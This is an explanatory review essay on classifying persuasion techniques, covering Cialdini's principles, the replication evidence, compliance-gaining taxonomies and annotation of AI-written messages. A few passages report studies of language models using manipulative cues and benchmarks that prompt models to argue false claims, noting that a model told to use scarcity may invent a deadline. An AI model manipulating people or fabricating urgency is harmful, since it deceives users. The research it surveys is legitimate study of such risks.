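# How persuasion techniques are classified in social psychology and machine learning, and whether the classifications fit AI-generated messages

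## What a persuasion technique is and what a classification has to do

A persuasion technique is a specific way of wording or staging a message to make the recipient more likely to agree with it or do what it asks. Examples include giving away a free sample before a sales pitch and announcing that an offer closes tonight. Social psychologists, communication researchers and marketers have listed such techniques for decades. The best-known list, by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, includes the principles of reciprocity (people feel a duty to repay a favour), scarcity (people want a thing more when it seems rare or about to run out) and social proof (people take what others do as evidence of what is right).

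Machine-learning researchers later used these lists for annotation, in which people or software mark which techniques from a taxonomy, a set of techniques with definitions, a text contains. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (Iyer and Sycara, 2019) describes two early projects. One team labelled 37 transcripts of hostage negotiations with Cialdini's principles, and Anand, Oard and Resnik (2011), in *Believe Me—We Can Do This!*, labelled attempts to persuade in blog posts. Researchers now also annotate text written by language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text how to write and classify it. The older lists come from watching people persuade people, and it is an open question how well they fit machine-written text.

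### Persuasion, compliance and technique

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state" through communication, where the other person keeps some measure of freedom. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri et al., 2025), a survey of computational work on persuasion, calls this definition widely adopted. O'Keefe did not expect it to settle every case. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* explains that he began with cases that nearly everyone would call persuasion and looked for what they share. "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense, so success is part of the idea. Taking a roommate's textbook is not persuading her to lend it, because she had no say. Threatening to evict her unless she lends it is a borderline case, because she has some choice but people disagree about whether she has enough freedom for it to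 count as persuasion.

That last requirement also affects how long a list of techniques is. The philosopher McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, holds that freedom separates persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. A list based on the second definition would therefore include deceptive techniques that a list based on the first would leave out.

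Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request may be open, like a doorstep collector's, or implicit, like an advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote. The person's beliefs don't have to change. By contrast, Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, hold that persuasion achieves private acceptance. A householder who gives the collector £5 to get him off the doorstep has complied without being persuaded that the charity is any good. Much of the research behind the famous principles counts purchases, donations and returned questionnaires, so it is direct evidence of compliance, and any change in belief has to be inferred.

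A technique is the smallest unit in a classification, and a category is a group of techniques. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) has 25 techniques in six categories, among them "Attack on Reputation", for arguments that go after people instead of the topic. The techniques in such a category are grouped because they resemble each other. Techniques can also be grouped under a principle of influence, a broad human tendency that is supposed to explain why they work. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini put two quite different techniques, the free gift and "door-in-the-face", under reciprocity because in both cases, on their account, the receiver feels that she owes something in return. Door-in-the-face opens with a request so large that people refuse it and then retreats to a smaller one. When researchers in Tempe, Arizona, asked passers-by to chaperone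 young offenders on a trip to the zoo, 17 percent agreed. When they first asked for two hours of counselling a week for two years, and asked about the zoo trip after the refusal, 50 percent agreed.

Authors do not agree on the vocabulary. The Slavic corpus calls its six broad groups "strategies", while *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a study of conversations about charitable donations, uses the same word for its 41 smallest units. The study began with 45 but merged several that were hard to tell apart in a trial run, such as moral appeals and appeals to values.

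### Attempts and successes

The word "successful" in O'Keefe's definition is a problem for anyone who works from text alone, because a message is evidence of what the sender tried to do but not of whether it worked. Richard Perloff's definition, which Oklahoma State University's *A Definition of Persuasion* adopts, avoids this problem by saying that communicators "try to convince" other people, so a failed appeal still counts. Iyer and Sycara write that successful persuasion consists of a persuasive act and its uptake by the other party. They built their classifier to detect only the act, and most text classifiers have the same limit.

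Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, define a persuasion attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, "regardless of the attempt's success". They argue that a message that fails with one reader may work on another, and that a language model can produce such messages cheaply and in bulk. Counting attempts is the right way to study what persuasive content a model will produce, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on readers. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reserves "success" for a measured change in belief, attitude or intended behaviour. Researchers usually establish this change by comparing answers before and after the message, or by comparing readers with non-readers. High ratings for message quality do not prove that such a change occurred.

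Experiments support the distinction. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, some of whom discussed a topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro while others read information cards. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely people were to change their beliefs or behaviour. Persuasiveness scores can also depend on a third quantity, a model's willingness to attempt the task. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published automated tests of persuasiveness and ran them on the same fifteen models. The rankings from the eight reliable tests agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This was partly because some models refused some of the tasks, and a refusal scored zero, the same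 as a failed attempt.

### Wording, situation and mental process

Consider an invented text message from a charity:

> "Two thousand of your neighbours have already given. We have posted you a free set of cards. Matched giving ends at midnight. Can you spare £5?"

In matched giving, another donor adds an equal sum to each gift. The final sentence is the request, and the other three encourage the receiver to agree. A researcher could classify those three by their wording, by the facts of the situation, or by what happens in the receiver's mind.

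| Sentence | Wording | Situation | Process in the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | A number of other people who gave | Did 2,000 people give, and do they live nearby? | She takes their giving as a sign that giving is right, or dislikes being the odd one out |
| Cards | A mention of a gift | Did the charity send the cards, and have they arrived? | She feels she owes something, or warms to the charity, or resents the trick |
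| Midnight | A deadline | Is there a matching donor, and does the offer really end? | She wants the chance more because it is closing, or works out that £5 today is worth £10 |

Anyone can read the wording, but checking the situation requires the charity's records, and finding out about the process requires an experiment, or at least a conversation with the receiver. The three can also support different conclusions about the same message. The third sentence is a lie if the charity made the donor up, but if a donor will double every gift until midnight, it is useful information and a sensible person may well act on it.

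Published definitions often mix these levels. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) defines social proof as highlighting what the majority does or believes, "assuming it's accurate and beneficial". An annotator who took that literally could not label the sentence about the neighbours without finding out how many of them gave. The European Commission's *Persuasion techniques glossary* defines repetition as presenting an idea repeatedly to make it familiar and memorable, and therefore more likely to be accepted. An annotator can count the repetitions but has to assume that they make the idea familiar. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares its own list of 48 strategies with 23 labels that machine-learning researchers use for news, 20 of which have a full or partial counterpart in the list. According to the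 paper, the two lists differ because the news labels describe rhetoric, which need not be false, whereas misinformation often fakes or degrades the evidence as well.

O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argued that researchers should define a kind of message by its features rather than by its effects. In one of his examples, some researchers had defined a strong fear appeal as one that frightens people more than a weak one does. If they then find that strong appeals persuade better, they have learned that messages which frighten people also tend to persuade them, but not what a health agency should put in such a message. If they define the appeal by its content, such as a graphic description of a disease, they can test separately whether the description frightens readers and whether frightened readers change their minds.

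O'Keefe was writing about experiments, but his argument applies at least as strongly to annotation. An annotator can see that a message mentions a gift, but if the label depends on whether the recipient feels indebted, she has to guess.

Psychologists may not know which feeling to look for, either. In the "that's-not-all" technique, a seller names a price and then, before the customer can answer, lowers it or adds something extra. Cialdini and Goldstein review several explanations: the customer may want to repay the seller's generosity, the first price may have changed her idea of what is reasonable, or she may be responding to an apparent bargain without much thought. Other researchers propose that the sudden change of offer disrupts her resistance. The seller's words are the same under every explanation, so anyone who classifies the technique by its mental process has to choose between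 explanations that researchers still dispute.

Reciprocity raises a different problem, because the favour that creates the duty to repay may have come before the message. Rhoads and Cialdini report an experiment in which researchers posted a survey with a $5 cheque enclosed, and 52 percent of people complied. When the researchers instead promised $50 on completion, 23 percent complied, hardly more than the 21 percent who did so with no payment on offer. This suggests that a promised payment doesn't make people feel they owe something in return.

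The charity's second sentence refers to a favour, the cards already in the post. If the charity never sent them, the message would read the same but there would be no favour. A favour can also influence people without being mentioned. In a 1971 experiment by Regan, which Rhoads and Cialdini also describe, a man called Joe gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the cola bought more, even if they disliked him. A transcript of Joe's sales pitch need not mention the drink. Iyer and Sycara's nearest label, "Favors/Debts", covers text that mentions returning a favour, which the charity's message never does.

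### What people want from a classification

People use lists of techniques for different purposes. Psychologists want to explain influence, so they need to group techniques by cause, even when the techniques look different, as the gift and the concession do. People who train salespeople, fundraisers and negotiators need a list short enough to remember. Cialdini developed his principles by taking part in this kind of work and noting which techniques the professionals taught and used most. Annotators need definitions that two people can apply to the same sentence with the same result, using only the text.

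Researchers also give language models lists of techniques as instructions. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the model argues for a false claim using each of eleven strategies in turn. In another, it chooses from fifteen manipulative strategies. The model then uses the definition of a technique as a guide to writing the message, and the facts of the situation matter again. A model told to use scarcity when there is no real deadline must either invent one or leave the technique out.

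Lawmakers and ethicists want to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Classifying a message's wording is not enough to determine whether it meets that condition, because harm depends on who receives the message and what happens as a result.

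A grouping that suits one of these jobs can be awkward for another. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* places guilt induction under norms, morality and values because it works through moral obligation, although the paper also describes it as psychologically manipulative. That is reasonable for studying how appeals work, but a regulator who counted manipulation by category would find guilt induction grouped with honest moral arguments.

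If psychologists and engineers used the same labels in the same sense, a company whose software found reciprocity in a chatbot's messages could use decades of experiments to predict their effect. But the cheque experiment tested money in an envelope, while a text classifier marks words about gifts. Someone would have to show that the words alone have a similar effect before the 52 percent could count as evidence about them.

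Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, found no universally accepted taxonomy for conversation in general. Most earlier work dealt with a single setting, such as negotiation, online forums or charity appeals. Researchers group techniques in five competing ways. Cialdini and those who follow him trace most influence to a few universal principles and treat techniques as ways of applying them. Researchers of compliance-gaining, the study of how people get others to do things, prefer long lists of the tactics people use in practice. Theorists who study mental processes sort techniques by how the receiver arrives at a response, such as by weighing arguments or relying on a shortcut. Machine-learning researchers build label sets around what annotators and models can mark in a text. Many ethicists and AI-safety researchers group techniques by how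 free they leave the receiver to choose, from open argument to coercion.

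## A few universal principles

Cialdini's short list of principles covers many techniques. A fundraiser who understands reciprocity can see that free address labels, a mint with the restaurant bill and a free home inspection all work in much the same way, and she can invent her own version. If the same few principles govern how people respond to requests everywhere, persuaders don't need experience with each particular product. Rhoads and Cialdini illustrate the appeal of this with an advertising-industry joke in which a frozen-food executive asks an agency whether it has advertised frozen food, then frozen vegetables, then spinach, and finally whether the spinach was whole leaf or chopped.

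### How Cialdini arrived at the list

Cialdini set out his principles in his 1984 book *Influence*, after working alongside people who persuade for a living. Rhoads and Cialdini explain why he started there. A car dealer whose methods work makes sales, stays in business and teaches them to trainees, while one whose methods fail has to drop them or go out of business. Effective methods should therefore accumulate over the years, and finding the same ones in many different trades is a good clue to what people in general respond to. Cialdini identified six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. Rhoads and Cialdini call social proof "social validation", and the host of a podcast from Paychex (2021), a payroll company, calls it "consensus".

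This is a good reason to take the trades seriously, but it can't show that any particular method works. That takes experiments, because car dealers don't usually run control groups, and a useless habit can survive for decades if it does little harm and successful dealers happen to have it. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes what Cialdini calls full-cycle social psychology, in which psychologists notice a technique in everyday life, test it, look for the reason it works and publish the results, and salespeople then learn it from books and training courses. Rhoads and Cialdini cite one study in which department store clerks sold significantly more clothes when they used any one of the six principles.

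Cialdini sorted the trades' techniques into six principles, then added a seventh, unity, in his 2016 book *Pre-Suasion*. Unity is the tendency to say yes to members of one's own group. In a passage that appears in Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini's 7th Principle?*, he writes that the principle "was hiding beneath the surface of my data all along". Jones and Simons, in the textbook *Persuasion in Society*, also credit him with seven principles, but they include contrast and leave out unity. Contrast concerns the order in which people encounter things, so that a £40 shirt seems cheap after a £300 suit. "Cialdini's seven principles" may therefore refer to either list.

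Cialdini says the principles work because they are shortcuts. People make too many decisions to weigh every fact, he told the marketing writer Roger Dooley in *Robert Cialdini on the New and Expanded Influence* (2021), so they repay favours, follow experts and do what similar people do, and these habits "normally steer us correctly". A seller who reports a real shortage is then helping the customer, while one who invents a shortage is faking a signal that people need. The shortcuts can also draw on evidence. If most households in a street have hired the same plumber, for example, that is evidence about the plumber. London Business School's *Influence the ultimate business skill* therefore understates the value of the seven principles when it presents them as working "beyond evidence and economic self-interest".

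### Reciprocity

Rhoads and Cialdini point out that the duty to return favours is useful because someone can help a neighbour move a heavy desk, or drive a colleague to work, and be fairly confident of getting help in return. Friends and business partners soon avoid anyone who takes without giving. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss found that every society also has an obligation to accept gifts. This makes the duty to return favours easy to exploit, because people who can't politely refuse a gift can end up owing a favour for something they never wanted. When the charity Disabled American Veterans put a few cents' worth of personalised address labels in its appeal letters, the response rose from 18 to 35 percent. Tupperware parties begin with games and a grab bag so that every guest has received something before the selling starts.

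In Regan's classic demonstration of reciprocity, Joe gave some participants a cola and then sold raffle tickets. On average he got back five times what the drink had cost him. More tellingly, participants who received no cola bought more tickets if they liked Joe, but liking him made no difference among those who had taken the drink. This is good support for treating reciprocity and liking as separate principles, because people seem to have bought tickets out of a feeling of debt even when they didn't like Joe.

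Regan's study is still one experiment. It is not among the 64 original studies listed on *Studies published in the 1970s*, a page in the atlas of replications kept by the open-science organisation FORRT, though someone may have repeated it without the atlas recording it. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) ran a similar experiment with 166 undergraduates, doing some of them a small favour before asking for something. They wanted to know whether people repay favours because others would think badly of them if they didn't, or because they would think badly of themselves. According to Cialdini and Goldstein, the team proposed that people repay in public to avoid shame and fear, and in private to relieve guilt and pity.

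Postal surveys provide firmer support. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1993 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which money enclosed with a questionnaire raised the return rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Similar sums promised on completion had no effect. The experiment with the $5 cheque fits this pattern. Most of the people who received the cheque but ignored the survey also never cashed it, apparently because they felt they would be taking something for nothing.

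Restaurant studies are harder to interpret. *The Science of Persuasion*, from Cialdini's organisation Influence at Work, reports that tips rose by around 3 percent when waiters left a mint with the bill and by 14 percent when they left two. When the waiter left one mint, walked away and then turned back with another for "you nice people", tips rose by 23 percent. Influence at Work attributes this increase to the gift being personal and unexpected. But the waiter also complimented the diners, and compliments belong under the principle of liking.

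The duty to repay also varies in strength from place to place. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey of employees at Citibank branches in four countries about when they felt obliged to help a colleague. Americans considered whether the colleague had recently done something for them. Employees in China considered whether the colleague had ties to someone in their own small group, especially someone senior. Those in Spain considered ties to their friends, and those in Germany consulted the official rules. Rhoads and Cialdini conclude that all four kinds of obligation probably exist in all four countries, at different strengths. "Universal" here means that the tendency exists everywhere, even if a free gift works better in some places than in others.

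### Scarcity

Rhoads and Cialdini give two reasons why scarcity makes things more attractive. Things that are hard to get are often better than things that are easy to get, so rarity is a fair clue to quality. People also dislike losing a freedom they had, a response psychologists call reactance. After Miami banned phosphate detergents, residents rated them gentler, more effective and easier to pour than people did in Tampa, where the detergents were still legal.

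Sellers exploit scarcity with limited numbers and deadlines. One photography company told parents that it had to burn unsold pictures of their children within 24 hours because it lacked storage space. A vacuum-cleaner firm taught its trainees to say that company policy forbade a second visit, which makes no sense because a second visit could lead to a sale. Cialdini and Dooley discuss a less clear-cut case, in which a travel website truthfully announces that one room is left at a given price while other rooms cost a few cents more. Cialdini calls such a claim true in detail but not in spirit.

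Some popular examples of the scarcity principle can be explained without it. Influence at Work reports that Concorde ticket sales rose sharply the day after British Airways announced in 2003 that it would stop flying the aircraft, and concludes that people wanted the flight more because it had become scarce. They may have, but anyone who had always meant to fly on Concorde now had to book before the flights ended, even if they wanted to go no more than before.

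An experiment can measure how much people want something separately from when they choose to get it. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, asked 146 female students at the University of North Carolina to each taste a chocolate chip cookie from a jar that held either two or ten cookies. The students then rated how much they would like to eat more, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all). For some students, a second experimenter had first swapped the jars, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He said either that his own participants had eaten more or fewer cookies than he expected, or that he had picked up the wrong jar by accident.

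Students who saw two cookies throughout gave an average rating of about 4.2, compared with 5.5 for those who saw ten throughout, where a lower rating meant a stronger wish. The average was lowest, at about 2.6, when ten cookies had become two because other people were eating them. It was 3.5 when the same loss was an accident. Worchel and colleagues suggest that students who knew others were eating the cookies may have reasoned that if everyone was trying them, they must be good. If so, social proof explains part of the strongest effect in this scarcity experiment.

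Later accounts tend to omit two results. The number of cookies in the jar made no difference to how good students said they tasted. Worchel and colleagues also found no significant price difference in this experiment between jars that had held two cookies all along and jars that had held ten all along, although Rhoads and Cialdini write that people with two cookies thought they would fetch a higher price.

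Worchel and colleagues also worried that students had guessed what the experiment was about, so they repeated part of it with 68 more women and used a long questionnaire to identify anyone who had. Of the 66 who agreed to taste the cookies, 13 had guessed. Scarcity had no effect when those 13 were included in the analysis. When they were excluded, the original pattern returned, and this time students put a significantly higher price on cookies that had been scarce all along (about 72 cents a pound, against 62 for abundant ones). Several of the other differences were not statistically significant. The researchers argue that the guessers were deliberately uncooperative, since their ratings went in the opposite direction. That may be right, but a result that appears only after removing a fifth of the participants is weak support for a universal principle.

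FORRT's list of studies from the 1970s does not include the cookie experiment either. The largest recent check on related work is *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* (O'Donnell and colleagues, 2021), which reran 20 studies of the psychological effects of scarcity and found some strong successes and some clear failures. Most of those studies looked at people who had been thinking about being short of something, such as money, rather than at the appeal of scarce goods. Two were closer to that topic, and both failed to replicate. According to FORRT's entry for *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences*, people chose about as many different vegetables on average when the products were scarce (2.92) as when they were abundant (2.86). In the replication that FORRT records for *The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions*, a limited-quantity promotion did not make people more aggressive.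 Neither study tested whether people want a rare thing more, so the failures don't count against that basic claim, but they do count against some of the broader effects that researchers have attributed to scarcity.

### Social proof

*Hotels re-explored*, a study of messages to hotel guests, explains that following other people is a reasonable shortcut because what many people do in a situation probably works. A guest who learns that most people find 20°C comfortable can set the air conditioning without experimenting. Persuaders can abuse this shortcut with false sales figures or invented testimonials. Indirect evidence of popularity may be especially convincing. Cialdini describes a car dealer who advertised for extra sales staff, citing high demand, and then sold more cars. He thinks listeners believed the claim because the advertisement was not aimed at them.

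In the best-known field test of social proof, Goldstein and colleagues put cards in hotel bathrooms asking guests to reuse their towels. They reported that more guests did so when the card said that most other guests reused theirs than when it appealed only to the environment. Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, repeated the experiment in two German hotels, with samples of 724 and 204. Some cards said that 75 percent of guests reused their towels, and others said the same of guests in that particular room. The cards described this behaviour as either current or from two years earlier. Both the social-proof cards and the environmental card increased reuse compared with no card, but the social-proof cards did no better than the environmental one. Naming a closer group, such as previous guests in the same room, had no consistent effect.

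Researchers then disagreed about how to combine the evidence. In 2016 Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers pooled seven published towel studies, most of which had found no significant effect individually. They calculated a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning that the combined data were about 37 times more likely if the social-proof message worked than if it did not. Carlsson, Schimmack and two co-authors replied that this number was far too high. Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016) explains that the calculation pooled dissimilar studies and assumed that the message worked equally well in all of them. It also ruled out in advance any chance that the message discouraged guests from reusing towels. When Carlsson and colleagues dropped these assumptions, the same studies provided "at best weak evidence" for the effect.

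This is evidence against recommending that hotels replace the environmental message with one about other guests. It is weaker evidence about whether people follow the crowd, because the environmental message also gave guests a good reason to reuse their towels. Most German guests also reused their towels anyway, so any message could have increased reuse only a little.

Even when social proof works, it can be used honestly only if most people already do the thing in question, and with green behaviour they often don't. *Hotels re-explored* describes an alternative called the dynamic norm, which means telling people that a growing number of others are taking something up. A café that used such a message persuaded customers to choose reusable cups over disposable ones.

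### Authority, liking, consistency and unity

The evidence that people use a principle as a shortcut is clearest for authority. Children learn to follow parents and teachers, who usually know more than they do, and adults extend the habit to doctors, lawyers and pilots. Rhoads and Cialdini describe an experiment in which mock jurors heard a scientist testify that a chemical had caused a worker's cancer. Strong credentials made him more persuasive only when he used technical language that the jurors could hardly understand. When he spoke plainly, they could judge the evidence for themselves.

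Deferring to authority becomes dangerous when people respond to signs of it, such as a title or a uniform, without checking whether the person has any real authority. Swindlers can easily fake these signs. In a 1966 study, an unknown man telephoned hospital nurses, said he was a doctor and asked them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. Ninety-five percent of the nurses were willing to do it.

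Liking is the tendency to agree with people one finds pleasant, similar to oneself or cooperative. It makes sense in ordinary life because friends are less likely than strangers to give self-serving advice. In negotiation exercises that Influence at Work describes, about 55 percent of business students reached a deal when told to get straight down to business, compared with 90 percent of those who first exchanged personal information and found something in common. A salesman who falsely tells each customer that he grew up nearby exploits the same tendency.

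Consistency leads people to act in line with what they have already said or done, especially in public. It saves them from reconsidering every decision and makes it easier for others to rely on them. Influence at Work reports that health centres reduced missed appointments by 18 percent by having patients rather than staff write the details on the appointment card. People can also act in line with how someone else has described them. In a 1980 study, researchers told a random half of 162 voters that their interview answers showed they were above-average citizens who were likely to vote. The description had nothing to do with their answers, but those voters were more likely than the others to vote in a local election a week later.

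Unity is harder to tell apart from the other principles. Cialdini argues that a person may be *like* us without being *one of* us. He cites a young woman collecting for charity on a college campus who more than doubled contributions by adding the sentence "I'm a student here, too." Trusting one's own group is often sensible, because its members tend to look after each other, but it can also lead people to reject a good idea because of who proposed it. Cialdini's example is that each American political party was suspicious of Covid vaccination when the other was promoting it. The campus experiment does not settle whether unity needs its own heading, because a fellow student is also similar to the people she is asking, and similarity is one of the standard causes of liking. Dooley remarked that unity almost seems like an extension of liking.

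### Three techniques that begin with a different request

Some techniques use a sequence of requests, and the principle behind them is less obvious than with a free gift. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the sender first asks for something so small that almost everyone agrees, and then asks for what she really wants. Dolinski recounts Freedman and Fraser's original 1966 experiments. When they telephoned housewives and asked whether several men could come and list all the household products in their homes, about 22 percent agreed. Among women who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier, 53 percent agreed. Familiarity with the caller could explain little of this difference, since the visit was accepted by only 33 percent of women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any, and by 28 percent of those who had only heard about the organisation.

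Freedman and Fraser then asked homeowners to put a large road-safety billboard in their front gardens. Fewer than 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Among those who had accepted a small road-safety sign two weeks earlier, 76 percent agreed, even though the second request came from a different, apparently unconnected person. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful raised agreement to about 47 percent.

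Cialdini classifies foot-in-the-door under consistency. The usual explanation is that people who have done a small good deed start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things, and want to live up to it. Rhoads and Cialdini report two findings that support this explanation. The technique starts to work on children at around six or seven, when they begin to understand lasting character traits. Among adults in one study, it worked only on those with a strong preference for consistency. However, in an experiment by Gorassini and Olson, a small request made people see themselves as more helpful, but this change did not account for their willingness to agree to the larger one.

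The low-ball technique also begins with agreement, but the sender then makes the terms worse. A car dealer offers an attractive price, lets the customer choose the car and perhaps take it home overnight, and then claims to have found a mistake in the calculation and raises the price. In a French study, smokers agreed to fill in a questionnaire and set a date, and only then learned that they would have to go without cigarettes for 18 hours beforehand. Eighty-five percent still agreed to take part, compared with 12 percent of smokers who knew about the condition from the start. This technique is also classified under consistency, because the customer or volunteer is reluctant to abandon a commitment, even after the reason for making it has gone.

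Door-in-the-face works in the opposite direction, from a large request to a smaller one. Cialdini puts it under reciprocity because he sees the sender's retreat as a concession that the receiver wants to return. But a day at the zoo may simply seem like a small favour after a request for two years of counselling, which would put the technique under contrast, in the version of the list that includes it. The 1975 zoo experiment had a third group, who heard the counselling post described but were asked only for the zoo trip. In that group 25 percent agreed, compared with 50 percent of those who had first refused the larger request, so hearing about a bigger job explains only a small part of the effect. Guilt at having refused could explain more of it, as could a general sense that one ought to help. Other researchers have found that people judge the exchange to be closer to helping than to bargaining.

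The effect has held up well. A team repeated the 1975 experiment 45 years later on another continent and found similar rates of compliance. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* presents the result as support for Cialdini's explanation, and FORRT counts the replication as a success. People also don't seem to resent the technique. In a blood-donation study by Cialdini and Ascani, 84 percent of donors who had first turned down a larger request were willing to leave a phone number for future appeals, compared with 43 percent of donors who had heard only the smaller request.

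### A list without a theory

Cugelman and Stibe (2023), in *Interactive Behavior Change Model (IBCM 8.0)*, name Cialdini's six or seven principles as an example of systems with "no central theory" that resemble "arbitrary curated lists". They object that readers cannot tell whether such a list is complete without asking its author. The history of the seventh principle, unity, supports their objection. Cialdini worked with six principles for three decades before he decided that his own data contained another, and he had published no rule that a reader in 1984 could have used to work out that unity was missing or that contrast did not belong.

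The best reply is that the list does have a rationale, the idea of a shortcut. It includes a tendency if following it usually leads to a good decision, if people rely on it without checking every fact, and if it works across many kinds of request. Recent editions of *Influence* also group the principles by three motives, which PathWise summarises as building relationships, reducing uncertainty and moving people to act. Defenders can also point out that Cugelman and Stibe are promoting a rival system, built around feedback loops. Cugelman and Stibe also concede that no universally accepted phenomenon qualifies as the ultimate cause of behaviour, so it would be unfair to demand a theory of that cause from Cialdini.

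The reply works better for some principles than for others. Authority and social proof are clues to what is true or wise, but a free cola from Joe is no evidence of whether his raffle tickets are worth buying. The reason to repay him is that people who never repay favors lose their friends. The reactance behind some scarcity effects isn't a shortcut either, because the residents of Miami weren't using the ban to work out which detergent cleaned best. Following any of the principles is usually beneficial, but that description is loose enough to include other habits too.

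Dolinski admires Cialdini's principles and thinks they explain a great deal, but he writes that they poorly fit techniques that rely on emotion, on catching people in a moment of thoughtlessness or on their wish to think well of themselves. Researchers also still disagree about why many techniques work, so they can often dispute the principle that Cialdini has assigned to a technique. Dolinski's solution is to group foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball in one chapter because in each of them a different request comes before the main one. Anyone who reads the exchange can confirm that order, whichever explanation of the technique is right.

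## Long lists of message tactics

A short list of principles leaves out differences that matter to people who write messages. Dolinski, for example, discusses the effect of adding "even a penny will help" to a request for money separately from the effect of reminding people that they are free to refuse. A fundraiser can test either phrase without deciding which human tendency it exploits. Since the 1960s, researchers of compliance-gaining have asked what people say and do when they want something from a child, a partner or a customer, and have tried to give each method its own name.

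### Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen techniques

The sociologists Marwell and Schmitt (1967), in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, set out to draw up a preliminary list that would cover the wide range of ways in which people seek compliance. They worked mainly from existing theories of power and influence, such as French and Raven's bases of power, and arrived at 16 techniques. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, reproduces their definitions. Eight of the techniques are claims about what will happen if the receiver agrees or refuses:

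| Source of the consequence | If the receiver agrees | If the receiver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The sender | Promise: I will reward you | Threat: I will punish you |
| "The nature of things" | Positive expertise: good things will follow | Negative expertise: bad things will follow |
| The receiver's own feelings | Positive self-feeling: you will feel better about yourself | Negative self-feeling: you will feel worse about yourself |
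| People the receiver values | Positive esteem: they will think better of you | Negative esteem: they will think worse of you |

The other eight are more varied. In pre-giving, the sender rewards the receiver before asking, and in debt, she reminds him of past favours. In liking, she is friendly and helpful to put him in a good mood, while in aversive stimulation, she punishes him until he gives in. In a moral appeal, she tells him that refusing would be immoral. In altruism, she asks him to comply because she badly needs it. In positive altercasting, she suggests that a good person would agree, and in negative altercasting, that only a bad person would refuse.

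Some of these distinctions matter in practice. In the postal survey experiment, money enclosed with the questionnaire worked far better than money promised on completion. Marwell and Schmitt call the first offer pre-giving and the second a promise, while a looser label such as "financial incentive" would cover both.

To find out how the techniques relate to each other, Marwell and Schmitt gave 608 undergraduates a questionnaire with 64 messages, one for each technique in each of four imaginary situations. For example, a father who wants his son to do his homework might use positive expertise by telling him that studying now will lead to college and an exciting job. Students rated each message on a six-point scale from "definitely would use" to "definitely would not use". On average, they were most willing to use positive expertise and least willing to use threats.

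Marwell and Schmitt then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying factor. They found five factors: rewarding activity, punishing activity, expertise, appeals to impersonal commitments, and appeals to personal commitments. Further analysis reduced these to two, one for positive messages and one for negative ones.

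### Five dimensions or one

Boster argued that Marwell and Schmitt had misread their factors. Factor analysis of these ratings shows which techniques the same people are willing to use. If students who would threaten someone would also call him immoral, the two ratings will correlate, even though the messages mean different things. Researchers can settle whether a promise counts as a reward by reading the definitions, since that depends on what the words mean.

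He also thought that a single dimension could explain the ratings. In his model, people imagine how a message would make the listener feel and reject it if that effect falls below their own ethical threshold. Let A be the emotional effect people expect a message to have, from very negative to very positive, and let T be one person's threshold. The probability that she would use the message is Φ(A − T), where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when A equals T. The more scrupulous she is, the higher her threshold and the more pleasant a message must be for her to accept it.

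One dimension can look like several because threats and friendly messages divide people at different points. Most people reject threats, so ratings of threats separate unscrupulous people from everyone else but do not distinguish moderately scrupulous people from very scrupulous ones. Most people accept friendly messages, so ratings of those separate only the very scrupulous from everyone else. Ratings of two threats therefore correlate strongly, as do ratings of two friendly messages, but ratings of a threat and a friendly message correlate weakly. Factor analysis assumes linear relationships, so it treats the two kinds of message as separate dimensions. Similarly, easy and hard questions in a test of a single ability can appear to measure different skills.

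If Boster is right, two techniques should correlate less strongly the further apart their average ratings are. He found roughly this pattern in Marwell and Schmitt's data and in a 1977 study of 168 people he conducted with Gerald Miller and two others. When he used factor analysis to divide the techniques into two groups, people's scores on the two groups still correlated at about 0.7 in both studies. Later researchers adopted the single scale. *Advocating for controversial issues* (2003) treats it as established that the techniques run from prosocial to antisocial.

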